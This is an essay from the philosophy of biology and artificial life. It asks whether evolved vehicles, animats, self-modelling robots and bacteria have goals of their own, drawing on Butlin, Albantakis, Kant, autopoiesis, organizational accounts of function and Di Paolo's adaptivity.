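A learning vehicle can pass credit for food back to the action that made the food reachable. Suppose it has to drive through a gap in a wall to reach food worth 10 points. All its value estimates start at zero, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it eats, the error is 10, so the value of driving to the food rises to 5, while the value of going through the gap stays at zero. On the next trial, going through the gap leads to a situation worth 5, so the error is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and the value of going through the gap rises to 2.25.

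Butlin holds that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning, responds to how outputs affect later inputs, and works to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes. He calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. By this definition, DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not. DQN would remain an agent if engineers froze its weights after training, because its actions would still result from that learning process. A network trained by supervised learning to imitate DQN would not be an agent, even if it made identical moves, because its training did not depend on what the moves led to.

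### Is selection on whole episodes enough?

Butlin's examples include Monte Carlo control, a method similar to a genetic algorithm, but not a genetic algorithm itself. The system goes through many complete episodes using fixed rules, and records the total reward that followed each action in each situation. It then changes its rules to favour the actions with higher average rewards. It never represents where an action leads, but the action's consequences still affect the recorded rewards. Butlin counts this as enough for agency.

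A genetic algorithm also scores complete episodes. A vehicle gets no score for driving through the gap, but it eats more by the end of the trial and so has a better chance of selection. Selection therefore favours driving through the gap because it leads to food. The algorithm records only one total for each genome, not which turn led to the food, but useful turns still tend to spread over many generations and many genomes.

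However, feedback about consequences changes the population, while the vehicle itself uses the same rules throughout the trial. Butlin says that a history of learning or selection of the right kind can ground goals, but his definition of an agent requires learning. If selection alone were enough, plants would be hard to exclude, because natural selection also favours traits by their effects over whole lives. So the vehicle is probably not an agent on Butlin's account.

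This verdict is less secure than the one about the imitator. In 2017 Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues used a simple genetic algorithm to set the weights of networks that played Atari games. Each network had more than four million weights, and on some games they outscored networks trained by Q-learning, the method used in DQN. Butlin excluded the imitator because its training ignored the consequences of its moves, but that is not true of these evolved players. If they are not agents, it is only because they didn't learn, and Butlin granted that requirement without fully defending it.

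Evolution can also produce controllers that learn. A vehicle whose evolved controller corrected its own estimates during its lifetime would meet Butlin's definition of agency. *E. coli* apparently would not, since it compares concentrations over four seconds but does not learn new rules from the results. This is consistent with Butlin's expectation that most animals are agents and most other organisms are not. But it means that people who say the bacterium has a purpose and the vehicle has none cannot be relying on his criterion.

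### Two animats with the same score

Butlin looks at how a system acquired its behaviour. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares the internal structure of animats that evolved in the same world and performed equally well.

In that world, 16 cells wide and 36 high, blocks fell one at a time while drifting left or right. An animat at the bottom could move one cell sideways per step, and its sensors switched on when a block was above them. It had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, and its fitness was the number of blocks it handled correctly. Its controller had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. These were simple logic gates, each on or off, and evolution determined the gates and the connections. All animats began with no connections.

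The experiment ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations. Perfect solutions evolved in 13 of them. Six of these solutions had recurrent connections, which let elements affect themselves or one another in a loop. The other seven were feedforward, with signals passing only from the sensors towards the motors.

An observer could describe any perfect animat as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Albantakis asked whether this description corresponds to anything in the animat. One approach is to measure how much information about the world its internal states contain, beyond what its sensors currently provide:

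$R = H(E : M \mid S)$

$R$ is the information that the chosen features of the environment ($E$) and the internal states ($M$) share once the sensor states ($S$) are known. A camera has an $R$ of zero, however many pixels it records, because it only copies what reaches its sensor. If a hidden element stored whether the block was drifting left or right, the sensors did not currently show this, and both directions were equally likely, $R$ would be 1 bit.

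$R$ tends to rise as animats evolve. But in a similar task, larger animats with ten hidden elements still reached only about 0.6 bits, so the task seems to require little representation of this kind. Albantakis also makes the more basic objection that someone has to choose the features in $E$ before calculating $R$, and that information an investigator can find in a network need not affect what the network does.

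Albantakis looked at how the elements constrain one another. If an AND gate is on, both of its inputs must have been on, which restricts the system's possible past states. $\Phi$ (phi) measures roughly how much of this causal information would be lost by dividing the system at its weakest point. In a feedforward network, $\Phi$ is zero because at least one part is unconstrained by the rest. Albantakis calls such a controller a cascade of switches and holds that any boundary drawn around it is arbitrary. In her recurrent example, two hidden elements constrain each other and form a small unit with $\Phi$ above zero, but the sensors and motors still lie outside it.

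On this view, only the recurrent animat contains anything that could have a goal, but Albantakis does not claim that it has one. Its two-element unit can make at most three distinctions, and she thinks intrinsic goals would require an enormous number of mechanisms. When she and her colleagues used a harder task, with four block sizes and more need for memory, the animats evolved more integrated networks. She thinks these animats are still a long way from having goals of their own.

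### What the measure assumes

$\Phi$ comes from integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's heavily disputed theory of consciousness. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, though some of its critics thought this went too far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had pointed out that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a huge $\Phi$ while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted that implication. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that a feedforward network can reproduce the behaviour of any recurrent one, so no behavioural experiment could confirm that the difference between the two matters. Albantakis agrees that feedforward networks could in principle do any task, but says they need more elements and are less flexible.

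The theory also poses a problem for her animats because it counts only physical causes. Albantakis says that each bit must have a mechanism whose state matters to other mechanisms, but inside an ordinary computer, the two hidden elements are values in memory that a processor reads and updates. Graham Findlay and colleagues, including Albantakis and Tononi, argued in 2024 that a computer doesn't have a network's causal structure just because it simulates that network. If they are right, neither animat was an integrated entity during the experiment. The recurrent network could be one only if someone built it as a physical circuit.

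Even without the theory, the experiment shows that equally fit systems can have very different internal structures. That is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone. But the experiment doesn't establish that a loop between two logic gates brings a system any closer to having a goal.

### Robots that model their own bodies

A loop is much simpler than a self-model. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body and used the result to walk. It first made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A randomised search then produced several candidate models of the body that could explain the recording. The robot then looked for a movement for which the candidates predicted different results, carried it out and used the outcome to improve them. After several rounds it took the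 best model, searched in simulation for a way to move forward, and tried it on the floor.

The researchers then removed part of a leg. The sensor readings no longer matched the model's predictions, so the robot revised the model and found a different gait. Nobody had told it what was missing or programmed a gait for a shortened leg.

Later robots build such models faster and for more kinds of movement. In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson reported that a robot arm had learned a self-model from random movements and used it to pick up and place objects. The arm could update the model after they replaced one of its parts with a deformed one. In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues used several cameras to train an arm to predict which points in space its body would occupy for any setting of its joints. In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson reported that robots could learn to simulate themselves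 from brief video of their own movements and use the simulation to detect and recover from damage.

These robots are more plastic and persistent than the vehicle. If someone crossed the motor wires of a self-modelling vehicle, it could discover that the command L now turned it right and change its commands accordingly.

### Grading purpose by how far a model looks ahead

The philosopher Majid Beni and the neuroscientist Karl Friston propose to grade purposes by the temporal depth of a system's model, meaning how far it reaches into the past and future. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) use Friston's free energy principle, on which one can describe a self-organising system as if it had a model of how hidden causes produce what it senses. For a system with model $m$, the free energy is

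$F = -\log P(o \mid m) + \mathrm{KL}\left[\,Q(s) \,\|\, P(s \mid o, m)\,\right]$

The first term is the surprise of an observation $o$, which increases as the observation becomes less probable under the model. The second measures how far the system's estimate $Q$ of the hidden causes $s$ is from the best estimate the model allows. If the model gives an observation a probability of one half, the surprise is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so $F$ is about 0.69 if $Q$ matches that best estimate and larger otherwise. A system can reduce $F$ by improving its estimate or by acting. For example, an animal that is too warm can register that it is hot or move into the shade.

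This description fits so many things that it cannot by itself pick out those with purposes. Beni and Friston apply it even to evolution. They therefore distinguish systems that only reduce their present free energy from those that also reduce the free energy they expect in future, by modelling the results of different actions. People, unlike the weather, can have goals in this stronger sense. The most advanced systems also model themselves and can estimate which course of action would best resolve their uncertainty. Beni and Friston do not say that simpler kinds of goal-directedness are fake.

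The vehicle ranks near the bottom of this scale because it responds only to its present sensor state. Bongard's robot ranks higher because it simulates ways of walking before trying them. *E. coli* ranks low too. Its receptors keep a trace of the last few seconds, but nothing suggests that it compares possible futures, and Beni and Friston mention single cells as systems that may lack advanced purpose. A damaged robot could therefore rank above a healthy bacterium. That is reasonable for a ranking of the ability to plan, but using the scale to test whether a goal is the system's own would reverse the judgement that most people make about the two.

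### Does the self-model create the goal?

In Bongard's experiment, the robot discovered the shape of its body and how to move it forward, but the researchers had chosen forward movement as the task. They could have chosen backward movement or standing still and used the same self-model. When a leg broke, the robot's self-model and gait changed, but the goal stayed the same.

A self-model can produce new subgoals. A robot that can predict the effects of a broken leg might avoid stairs without being told to, and so act for a reason that nobody had put into it. Yet it would avoid stairs only because a fall would interfere with its task, and the subgoal would lapse if its task no longer required legs.

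The model also provides a standard of correctness that does not depend on an observer. After the damage, the robot's predictions were wrong, and their mismatch with its sensor readings was enough to cause a correction. However, this standard applies to the model's accuracy, so an accurate model of a robot lying on its back meets it as well as an accurate model of a robot walking.

Supporters of the free energy principle might object that this separates models from goals too sharply. In their framework, the goal is part of the model, because a system's model includes the states it expects to be in. An animal that "expects" a body temperature of 37 degrees will act to keep it there. But a programmer could enter any temperature into a robot's model and the robot would act to reach it just as reliably, whereas an animal that "expected" 50 degrees would soon die.

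## Why do some philosophers require self-maintenance?

Some philosophers think a system has ends of its own only if its activity helps to keep it in existence. For them, the important difference between an animal and the robot is that the animal's survival depends partly on its body temperature, while the robot's temperature setting has no such role.

Immanuel Kant gave the idea its classic form in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He described an organism as a natural purpose, a thing that is both cause and effect of itself, and used a tree as his example. A tree produces other trees of the same kind. It also produces itself, since it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own kind of material. Its parts also sustain each other. The branches produce leaves, the leaves feed the branches, and a tree that repeatedly loses its leaves will die.

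Kant thought that the parts of any purposeful object are there for the sake of the whole, and that the parts of a natural purpose must also produce one another and thereby the whole. A watch doesn't meet the second requirement. One wheel moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch can't replace a lost wheel, repair itself or produce another watch. An outside cause, the watchmaker, produces its parts. The food-seeking vehicle also fails the requirement, because its sensors affect its motors through its control table, but none of these parts makes any of the others.

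Kant held that we have to think of organisms as natural purposes, but he doubted that we could know they are. Most of his successors are less cautious. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, present-day defenders of organizational accounts often cite his phrase "organised and self-organising being" as the forerunner of their own idea.

### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things in much the same way but left out purpose. They coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a distinct unit in space. A cell is the standard example. Its metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, which keeps the chemicals involved in metabolism from leaking away. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and other firms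 make its machines.

Maturana and Varela said that autopoietic systems have no goals. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) traces this denial to two kinds of teleology that Maturana and Varela rejected. One located an organism's purposes in a genetic program, which singles out the genome from the other processes that hold a cell together. The other relied on evolutionary history, which in their view explains nothing about how an individual organism works.

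Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant* (2002), he and Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis shows how natural purposes can really exist. A cell has to keep producing itself in surroundings that tend to break it up, so those surroundings matter to it. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to a metabolism that needs it. Weber and Varela drew on Hans Jonas, who had pointed out that an organism stays the same individual only by constantly exchanging its material, so it always needs something. They concluded that an organism has an immanent purpose, to continue its own existence, and that other things are good or bad for it in relation to that purpose.

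Barrett asks whether this argument restores genuine teleology or only offers a more sophisticated explanation of why organisms seem to have it. The question is fair, because Varela had considered the same self-producing cell thirty years earlier and found no goals in it, and he didn't change his mind because of any new fact about cells. Weber and Varela therefore need a further argument that this kind of circle amounts to having an end. The organizational account is the most detailed attempt to give one.

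### Three conditions

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) wanted a theory that explains both why a trait is there and what it does now. They thought the selected-effect account explains only why the trait is there. If a heart's function depends entirely on what earlier hearts did, we learn nothing about a living animal by stating its heart's function. Cummins's analysis explains only what a part does now, and it attributes functions to parts of far too many systems.

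On their account, a trait has a function in a system if and only if:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart helps keep the body alive by pumping blood, which carries nutrients and oxygen. The body, in turn, grew the heart and supplies its muscle with blood. The body also produces lungs, kidneys and many other organs that do different jobs.

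Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, because the body does not make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call it useful but do not give it a function. A diseased heart that no longer pumps properly meets the second condition but fails the first, which is how they explain malfunction. To say that such a heart ought to pump, however, they have to compare the patient with a class of similarly organized bodies, and they admit that the choice of class depends on context. So the standard of success does not come entirely from the individual system, at least when a part has stopped working.

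A trait can have a function without being essential to life. People can live without sight, but someone who goes blind has to find new ways to get around and obtain food, so their eyes had contributed to how they stayed alive before. Mossio and colleagues even allow that noses may have a secondary function of holding up spectacles, though most philosophers treat this as accidental usefulness.

The self-maintenance account often gives the same results as the selected-effect account, but not always. On the self-maintenance account, an organ that evolved for some purpose but now does nothing has lost its function. If Dong and Piccinini's mutant bacterium makes an enzyme that digests the new sugar and helps keep the cell alive, the enzyme already has a function, even before selection has acted on it.

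### How a membrane and an enzyme maintain each other

These conditions describe a circle of cause and effect, and such circles are common in nature. Mossio and Bich try to say which kind is special, using the notion of a constraint. A constraint affects how a process goes but remains unchanged while the process lasts. A slope constrains a ball rolling down it. An enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up, since the reaction uses up the starting materials but leaves the enzyme as it was.

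How a constraint's parts are arranged can matter as much as what they are. In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) argue that a configuration has causal powers its parts would not have separately. A cell membrane, for example, holds in the cell's contents, but its fatty molecules could not do this if they were scattered through water.

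Now take a membrane and the enzymes inside it. Some of these enzymes speed up reactions that make fatty molecules for the membrane. The membrane, in turn, keeps in the ingredients from which the cell makes enzymes. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen wrote a constraint as an arrow from what goes into a process to what comes out. In his notation, with $E$ for the enzymes, $M$ for the membrane, and $A$ and $B$ for raw materials, the relations are

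$E: A \to M \qquad\qquad M: B \to E$

Each constraint acts on the process that produces the other. Enzymes break down and membranes need renewing, so if either stopped working, both would eventually disappear. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence closure of constraints. In a real cell, it involves many more constraints, including the DNA that serves as a template for the cell's proteins. The cell is closed only in this sense, because $A$ and $B$, and the energy to transform them, must keep coming in from outside.

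A steam engine has constraints too. Its cylinder and piston turn the expansion of hot gas into useful work instead of letting the heat disperse. That work turns a wheel or pulls a train, but none of it makes cylinders or pistons. A cell uses some of its work to make the constraints that the work depends on.

The water cycle fails for a different reason. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill seas and lakes, and water evaporates to form clouds. Georg Toepfer has argued that cycles like this, in which each stage helps to bring about the next, are teleological. Mossio and Bich disagree because the water does not produce what directs it, such as the slope of the land. Rivers do cut into their beds, but water would go on circulating even if they didn't. Their standard is stricter than Tugby's, under which the water cycle might just count as goal-directed.

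### From closure to purpose

Mossio and Bich identify an organism's goal with the conditions of its own existence. An organism's activity helps produce the conditions it needs to exist and stay active. For example, an animal has a heart because the heart pumps blood, and this "because" is causal, since without the pumping the animal and its heart would soon cease to exist. A knife is for cutting, but cutting does not help it last, except that people may look after a good knife.

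In the self-maintenance account, causes still come before their effects. Today's heartbeats, for example, supply blood to the heart muscle that will beat tomorrow. Rosen, like Mossio and Bich, describes closure as a dependence between parts, without reference to any particular moment, but each process in it still occurs in the ordinary order of time.

Closure is also supposed to provide a standard of success. The system must behave in certain ways to continue existing, so its conditions of existence are the norms of its activity. Feedback alone cannot provide such norms. Cybernetics defines a system's goal as the range within which it keeps some variable, whether a designer picked that range or the system would fall apart outside it. Mossio and Bich think this difference is what separates an organism's purposes from a machine's.

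Their argument explains well why the animal's temperature seems more its own than the robot's. It explains less well why "must" expresses a standard. A cell has to take in sugar or break down, much as ice has to stay below zero or melt, and both are facts about what happens. The fact about the cell becomes a standard for it only if continuing to exist is in some way the point of what the cell does, or is good for it, and not everyone will accept that.

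### The bacterium and the vehicle

The flagella of *E. coli* show how it meets all three conditions. The cell makes the protein for its flagella and keeps a higher concentration of protons outside its membrane than inside. Protons flowing back in through the flagellar motors make them turn. The membrane therefore helps power the swimming, the swimming tends to bring the cell to food, and the cell uses food to make more membrane. The flagella contribute to the cell's maintenance, the cell produces them, and they do a different job from its enzymes and DNA.

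Swimming is not essential to *E. coli*, since a mutant without flagella can grow well in stirred broth, where the food comes to it. Like eyes, flagella are useful but not vital, and as one would expect, the cell makes fewer of them when food is plentiful. When a cell swims towards a chemical it can't use, its receptors and motors are working normally but contribute nothing to its maintenance. A defender of the self-maintenance account can say that the cell has failed by its own standard, which is an advantage over views based only on the movement.

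The vehicle does much worse. It fails the first condition because the rule "food left, turn left" does not help to maintain it. Its food is only a number, and a vehicle that finds none still completes the trial with the same control table it started with. It would drive just as well if someone ran it again a year later.

The vehicle fails the second condition too. In Rosen's notation, the control table is an arrow from sensor states to actions, and nothing in the vehicle produces that arrow. The genetic algorithm put the table together, and the computer's memory preserves it. For the third condition, Mossio and colleagues require the system to produce its own different parts. The vehicle has parts with different jobs, but it didn't produce them. A cell's components eventually disintegrate when the cell is taken apart, but Mossio and Bich mention that a computer's components don't.

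Bedau and Packard's bugs are a closer case, because a bug whose store of food runs out dies. Eating keeps a bug in its world, so the genes that lead it to food arguably meet the first condition. But the bug dies because an instruction in the program removes it. Without that instruction, a starving bug would have continued indefinitely with all 1,024 genes intact.

A defender of the bug might reply that this instruction is a law of nature in the bug's world, just as decay is in ours. Even so, the cell uses atoms and energy from sugar to make new enzymes and membrane, while the bug's units of food don't build or preserve any of its genes. They are only a quantity that another part of the program checks. Some researchers have tried to build artefacts that do more to maintain themselves, but genetic algorithms don't normally produce them.

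### Better and worse

Self-maintenance as described so far is all or nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell needs at least 10 units of stored energy to keep renewing its parts. It produces itself with either 60 units or 12, but falls apart with 9. An observer can see that having only 12 units is dangerous, but if nothing in the cell responds to the danger, it is hard to see how having 12 could be worse than having 60 from the cell's own point of view.

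In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo criticized Weber and Varela's account, arguing that autopoiesis explains why a system persists or dissolves, but not how things can go better or worse for it while it persists. A cell might be robust enough to survive many disturbances and still treat them all alike. For sugar to be attractive to a cell, and not merely necessary, the cell must be able to register whether it is doing better or worse.

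Di Paolo called the missing property adaptivity. An adaptive system can, at least sometimes, distinguish changes that move it towards the limits of its survival from changes that move it away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. If the cell's survival limit is 10 units of energy, an adaptive cell with 12 units responds differently when its energy is falling than when it is rising, and acts to reverse a fall. It can detect the danger before it crosses the limit and dies. The concept can therefore accommodate stress, fatigue and illness, in which an organism is still alive but not doing well.

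Some of what *E. coli* does seems to be adaptive. It makes the enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose, which it prefers, is scarce. Its response to oxygen depends on its metabolism. Its steering towards many other chemicals fits the definition less well, since the cell compares concentrations outside it over a few seconds and may not detect the state of its own reserves.

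Di Paolo meant adaptivity to supplement self-production, not replace it. A programmer could give the vehicle a sensor for its stored energy, and evolution might then produce a controller that steers toward food only when the store is low. This would look like adaptivity, but a thermostat also distinguishes a fall in temperature from a rise and acts to reverse the change. Neither the vehicle's stored energy nor the temperature keeps the system's own parts in existence.

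Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe later work of this kind as extending the theory of autopoiesis and perhaps departing from it. Organizational theorists have moved in a similar direction. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) argues that closure of constraints is too narrow a basis for teleology because it concentrates on how organisms produce and replace their parts. He bases teleology on an organism's ability to control its own internal processes and behaviour in ways that maintain the organism. This fits the bacterium's search for food much better than a theory about making membranes does, but it also gives more weight to regulation, which engineers already know how to build.

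### Candle flames and hurricanes

A candle flame also helps keep itself going. It stays hot enough for the wax vapour to burn, it melts and vaporizes more wax, and the hot air rising from it draws in fresh oxygen and carries away waste gases. Hurricanes and whirlwinds maintain themselves too. If self-maintenance is enough to give something a purpose, a flame seems to burn in order to keep burning.

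Mossio, Saborido and Moreno replied in 2009 that such systems are not differentiated. A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to a single pattern, and the flame does not produce separate structures with separate jobs, so its parts have no functions. This is a reasonable reply about parts, but it does not address whether the whole flame has a purpose. In the same paper, they held that the circular dependence between a flame and its chemical reactions is enough for teleology and for a norm.

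By 2014, Mossio and Bich reserved the word "closure" for networks of several constraints that depend on one another, which a flame does not have. That left the question of whether a flame produces even one constraint on itself, and they found physicists and philosophers divided. The same question arises for a liquid heated evenly from below. Above a certain temperature difference, billions of molecules begin to circulate in neat cells, and the cell a molecule is in determines which way it turns. Some researchers say that the pattern thereby helps maintain itself. Others say that the heat and the container are enough to explain everything, and that the pattern is only a description of what the molecules do and has no influence on them.

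Mossio and Bich accept that if the first group is right, flames and hurricanes have a minimal teleology, though they add that it would have almost nothing else in common with an organism's. They also don't object in principle to purposes in ecosystems, provided that somebody can show closure there.

The concession has an odd consequence for artificial evolution. A candle flame would be closer to having a purpose of its own than a controller evolved over a thousand generations to find food, because the flame helps to sustain itself and the controller doesn't. Requiring adaptivity makes this less odd. A flame doesn't respond when its wax runs low, so nothing is better or worse for it while it burns. On Di Paolo's view, both fall short of the bacterium, the flame because it isn't adaptive and the controller because it doesn't sustain itself.

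Garson objects more generally that closure of constraints applies to many simple systems that nobody would call alive. *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* responds by treating closure as a model that aims at generality, so it should not be judged by whether it picks out exactly the living things. Biologists may be right to use it this way, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular system has a purpose, because how well a general model fits a system does not settle that question.

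### Traits that do nothing for their bearer

Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. Their eggs and sperm clearly have functions, but they do not keep the salmon alive, and the effort of spawning helps to kill the fish. Some strains of *E. coli* carry genes that make a cell burst and release a toxin. The toxin kills competing bacteria, which may benefit the cell's relatives but not the cell itself. Such traits appear to fail the first condition.

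Mossio and colleagues accepted that reproductive traits have no function in relation to the individual organism. They suggested that these traits could have functions in larger self-maintaining systems to which individuals belong, such as a line of descent, in which each generation produces the next. They admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of those larger systems.

In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) defended a single definition for both traits that maintain an organism and traits that produce a new one, rather than a separate definition for each. They argued that a trait maintains an organization, and that the same organization can continue from parent to offspring even though the individual changes. On this view, an ovary helps maintain the organization that produces ovaries, just as a heart helps maintain the organization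 that produces hearts.

The proposal that reproduction continues self-maintenance is very plausible for a dividing bacterium. *E. coli* reproduces by building a ring of protein around its middle and pinching itself in two. Each daughter gets part of the membrane and a share of the enzymes, which keep working throughout, so it would be arbitrary to say that self-maintenance had stopped and begun again. The proposal is less obvious for the salmon, whose only material contribution to each offspring is a single cell and some yolk. It also makes it harder to say whose purpose reproduction serves, because the organization that continues no longer belongs to any one fish.

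A single vehicle does not qualify as self-maintaining. If lines of descent can qualify, a line of vehicles might, but only if something in the line does the copying. A salmon makes its own eggs, and a bacterium builds the ring that divides it, but the vehicles contribute only a score.

### Is this a historical account after all?

The organizational account is attractive partly because it seems to make functions independent of the distant past. Barandiaran (2002), in *Function*, held that the heart of an accidental double such as Swampman has a function because it is helping to maintain the body. By the three conditions above, this is not quite right at the first beat, because lightning made the heart and the body has not yet done anything for it. After a few minutes, the claim is much stronger because the body has kept the heart supplied with blood. The account therefore requires minutes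 of history rather than millions of years.

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that the organizational account is a version of the historical theory it was meant to improve on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their objection starts from what parents provide for their offspring, whether in egg and sperm or through their behaviour. An egg does not help to maintain the mother who made it, so the circle of self-maintenance has to run through at least two generations, from an ovary to an egg to a daughter with an ovary of her own. The daughter's ovary is then there because an earlier ovary released eggs, and this explanation has the same structure as Wright's historical account.

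Mossio and colleagues had already said that their definition was consistent with Wright's. They answer the charge by saying that closure describes how traits and organization depend on each other in any period, so it covers past and present functions alike. This works well for hearts, because one can observe the whole circle of dependence within a single animal. But Artiga and Martínez seem to be right that for ovaries, any full turn of the circle includes earlier ovaries.

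Even if the organizational account requires a history, it differs from a selected-effect account. Selection requires alternatives, but a trait can help maintain an organization that has never had any. If every member of a species had always had the same kind of ovary, the ovaries would still have a function on the organizational account, but not on the selected-effect account, because there would have been no variants to select among. Selection has favored the vehicle's rule over alternatives for generations. But the organizational account would require a history in which a system made and maintained its own parts, and the vehicle's ancestors did no more of that than the vehicle does.

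## Can an evolved program or robot maintain itself in the required sense?

The vehicle does nothing to keep itself in existence, but some evolved robots do seem to look after themselves. Floreano and Mondada's robot returned to its charging patch, which preserved its ability to drive. Yet a robot with a flat battery still has the same wheels, circuits and controller, and it will drive again whenever someone charges it. A bacterium that goes without energy for long enough loses its membrane and enzymes, and giving it sugar will not revive it.

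Regulating a system is also different from protecting it. A system regulates an internal variable if it acts to keep that variable within limits, as a mammal does with its temperature, and it can do this without going anywhere. The organizational account requires more than protection or regulation, because the system must produce the parts that do this work, as *E. coli* produces its flagella and enzymes. Researchers have evolved robots that protect and regulate themselves, but getting robots to produce their own parts has proved much harder.

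### Robots that got used to reversed vision

In an experiment from 1962, a person wore spectacles that swapped left and right, and gradually learned to get around in them. Di Paolo simulated something similar in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). He evolved robots to approach a long series of lights while keeping the activity of each artificial neuron within set bounds. If a neuron's activity went out of bounds, its connections changed until the activity returned. The idea came from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who thought that an adaptive system reorganizes itself whenever an essential variable leaves its limits.

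Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right vision, which had never happened to their ancestors. The robots could no longer find the lights. In most cases the swap also pushed some of their neurons out of bounds, so the connections started to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

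When Di Paolo's robots missed the lights, the only internal sign was neural activity that was too high or too low. Unlike Bongard's four-legged robot, they had no model of their own bodies.

It isn't obvious why stabilising the neurons should restore light-seeking, since a robot might stabilise them just as well by sitting in the dark. The two went together because selection had favoured robots whose neurons were stable while they approached lights. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, concede that this link is contingent, and that an organism's metabolism and its search for food depend on each other much more closely. A simulated neuron does not decay when its activity leaves the bounds, so a robot could stay in that state forever without losing any of its parts. The robots did regulate themselves, but the quantity they regulated mattered only because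 Di Paolo had set up the experiment that way.

### An agent that gives itself instructions

Di Paolo and Iizuka define an autonomous system as a set of processes that together generate and sustain the system under precarious conditions, meaning that each process would tend to run down without the rest of the system. A robot does not meet this definition merely by working without a remote control. To show why, they built an agent that sets its own goals in a sense they consider worthless.

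The agent moved left and right while circles and diamonds fell towards it. Artificial evolution produced a controller that caught circles when an external signal was 0 and diamonds when it was 1, and the best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. A circuit of two neurons then replaced the external signal. This circuit oscillated until the agent's sensors detected an object, then settled at a high or low value depending on where it was in its cycle. Without any external signal, the agent now caught some objects of each shape and avoided others, and its behaviour might have seemed capricious to an onlooker.

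But the two-neuron circuit could just as well have been in another room, sending its signal by radio. Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that the circuit only replaces the person holding the remote control, and that a less obvious version of the same arrangement would be no better. They conclude that "autonomy is not a function", meaning that autonomy depends on how a system is organized, not on any task that one component performs.

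The radio example is not conclusive by itself, because a surgeon might one day connect two parts of a brain by radio, and the patient would not lose their goals as a result. By the definition, a better reason is that the two neurons and the rest of the controller do not keep each other going. The neurons would go on oscillating if someone deleted the rest of the controller, and the rest of the controller would respond just as readily to any other signal.

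For their preferred approach, they describe a wheeled robot with sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Each neuron has two bands of acceptable activity, one for approaching A and one for approaching B. The connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ changes by

$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta_{ij}\,z_i\,p_j(z_j)$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the firing rates of the two neurons and $\eta_{ij}$ is a constant set by evolution. The factor $p_j$ is zero as long as the receiving neuron is in either band, so the connection stays as it is. Outside the bands, the connection changes in a direction that tends to bring the neuron back.

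When both lights were present, the robot always went to one of them. In a series of 100 presentations, it approached B for the first 25, then A for about 35, and then switched again. The researchers also tested the robot with the lights in other positions, starting it from the internal states it had reached at various points in the series. At some points it went to the light it currently preferred almost regardless of where the lights were, but close to a switch its choice depended heavily on their positions. The preference came from the interaction of the whole network with the robot's surroundings, not from a component of the controller responsible for choosing a light.

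This is closer to how an animal forms a habit, but Di Paolo and Iizuka say the robot is still not autonomous. Its body, sensors and wiring need no upkeep, and the bands are arbitrary and never change. They regard it as a model of some aspects of autonomy, and a model can help explain autonomy without being autonomous itself.

Di Paolo and Iizuka also doubt that running evolution for longer would be enough to produce autonomy. In an experiment by Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Inman Harvey, a robot had to find a goal that it could not see from a distance. A light stood near the goal in half the cases and far from it in the other half, so the robot could do well by learning which case it was in. When robots were scored only on how often they reached the goal, they evolved a fixed strategy, such as always going left, which worked half the time. They evolved to learn from the light only after the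 researchers had rewarded approaching it in the early generations. More sophisticated behaviour may therefore need more help from a designer. Di Paolo and Iizuka see no contradiction between such help and autonomy, as long as the designer sets up conditions in which a system can build itself instead of specifying the system.

### Two components that keep each other moving

A genetic algorithm scores individuals, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as one system before evolution begins. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to evolve a system that establishes its own boundaries. The philosopher Alvaro Moreno and his colleagues in San Sebastián raised another objection, that the building blocks of a simulation are inert, whereas molecules have their own tendencies to react and combine.

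Froese and Di Paolo (2008) accept in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* that artificial evolution will not create a metabolism, but they propose a way round the problem of individuals. The algorithm could select components, and researchers could then look for a self-sustaining system that arises among them.

The example has two identical components on a line, each with a controller of three neurons and one sensor. The sensor comes on when their centres are less than 20 units apart, but it does not indicate the other component's direction or speed. A pair scored higher the farther from its starting positions it made contact, so the components had to find each other and then travel in the same direction. They evolved to do this by repeatedly moving in and out of contact. Each contact changed a component's speed, which led to the next contact, and the pair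 oscillated as it travelled along the line.

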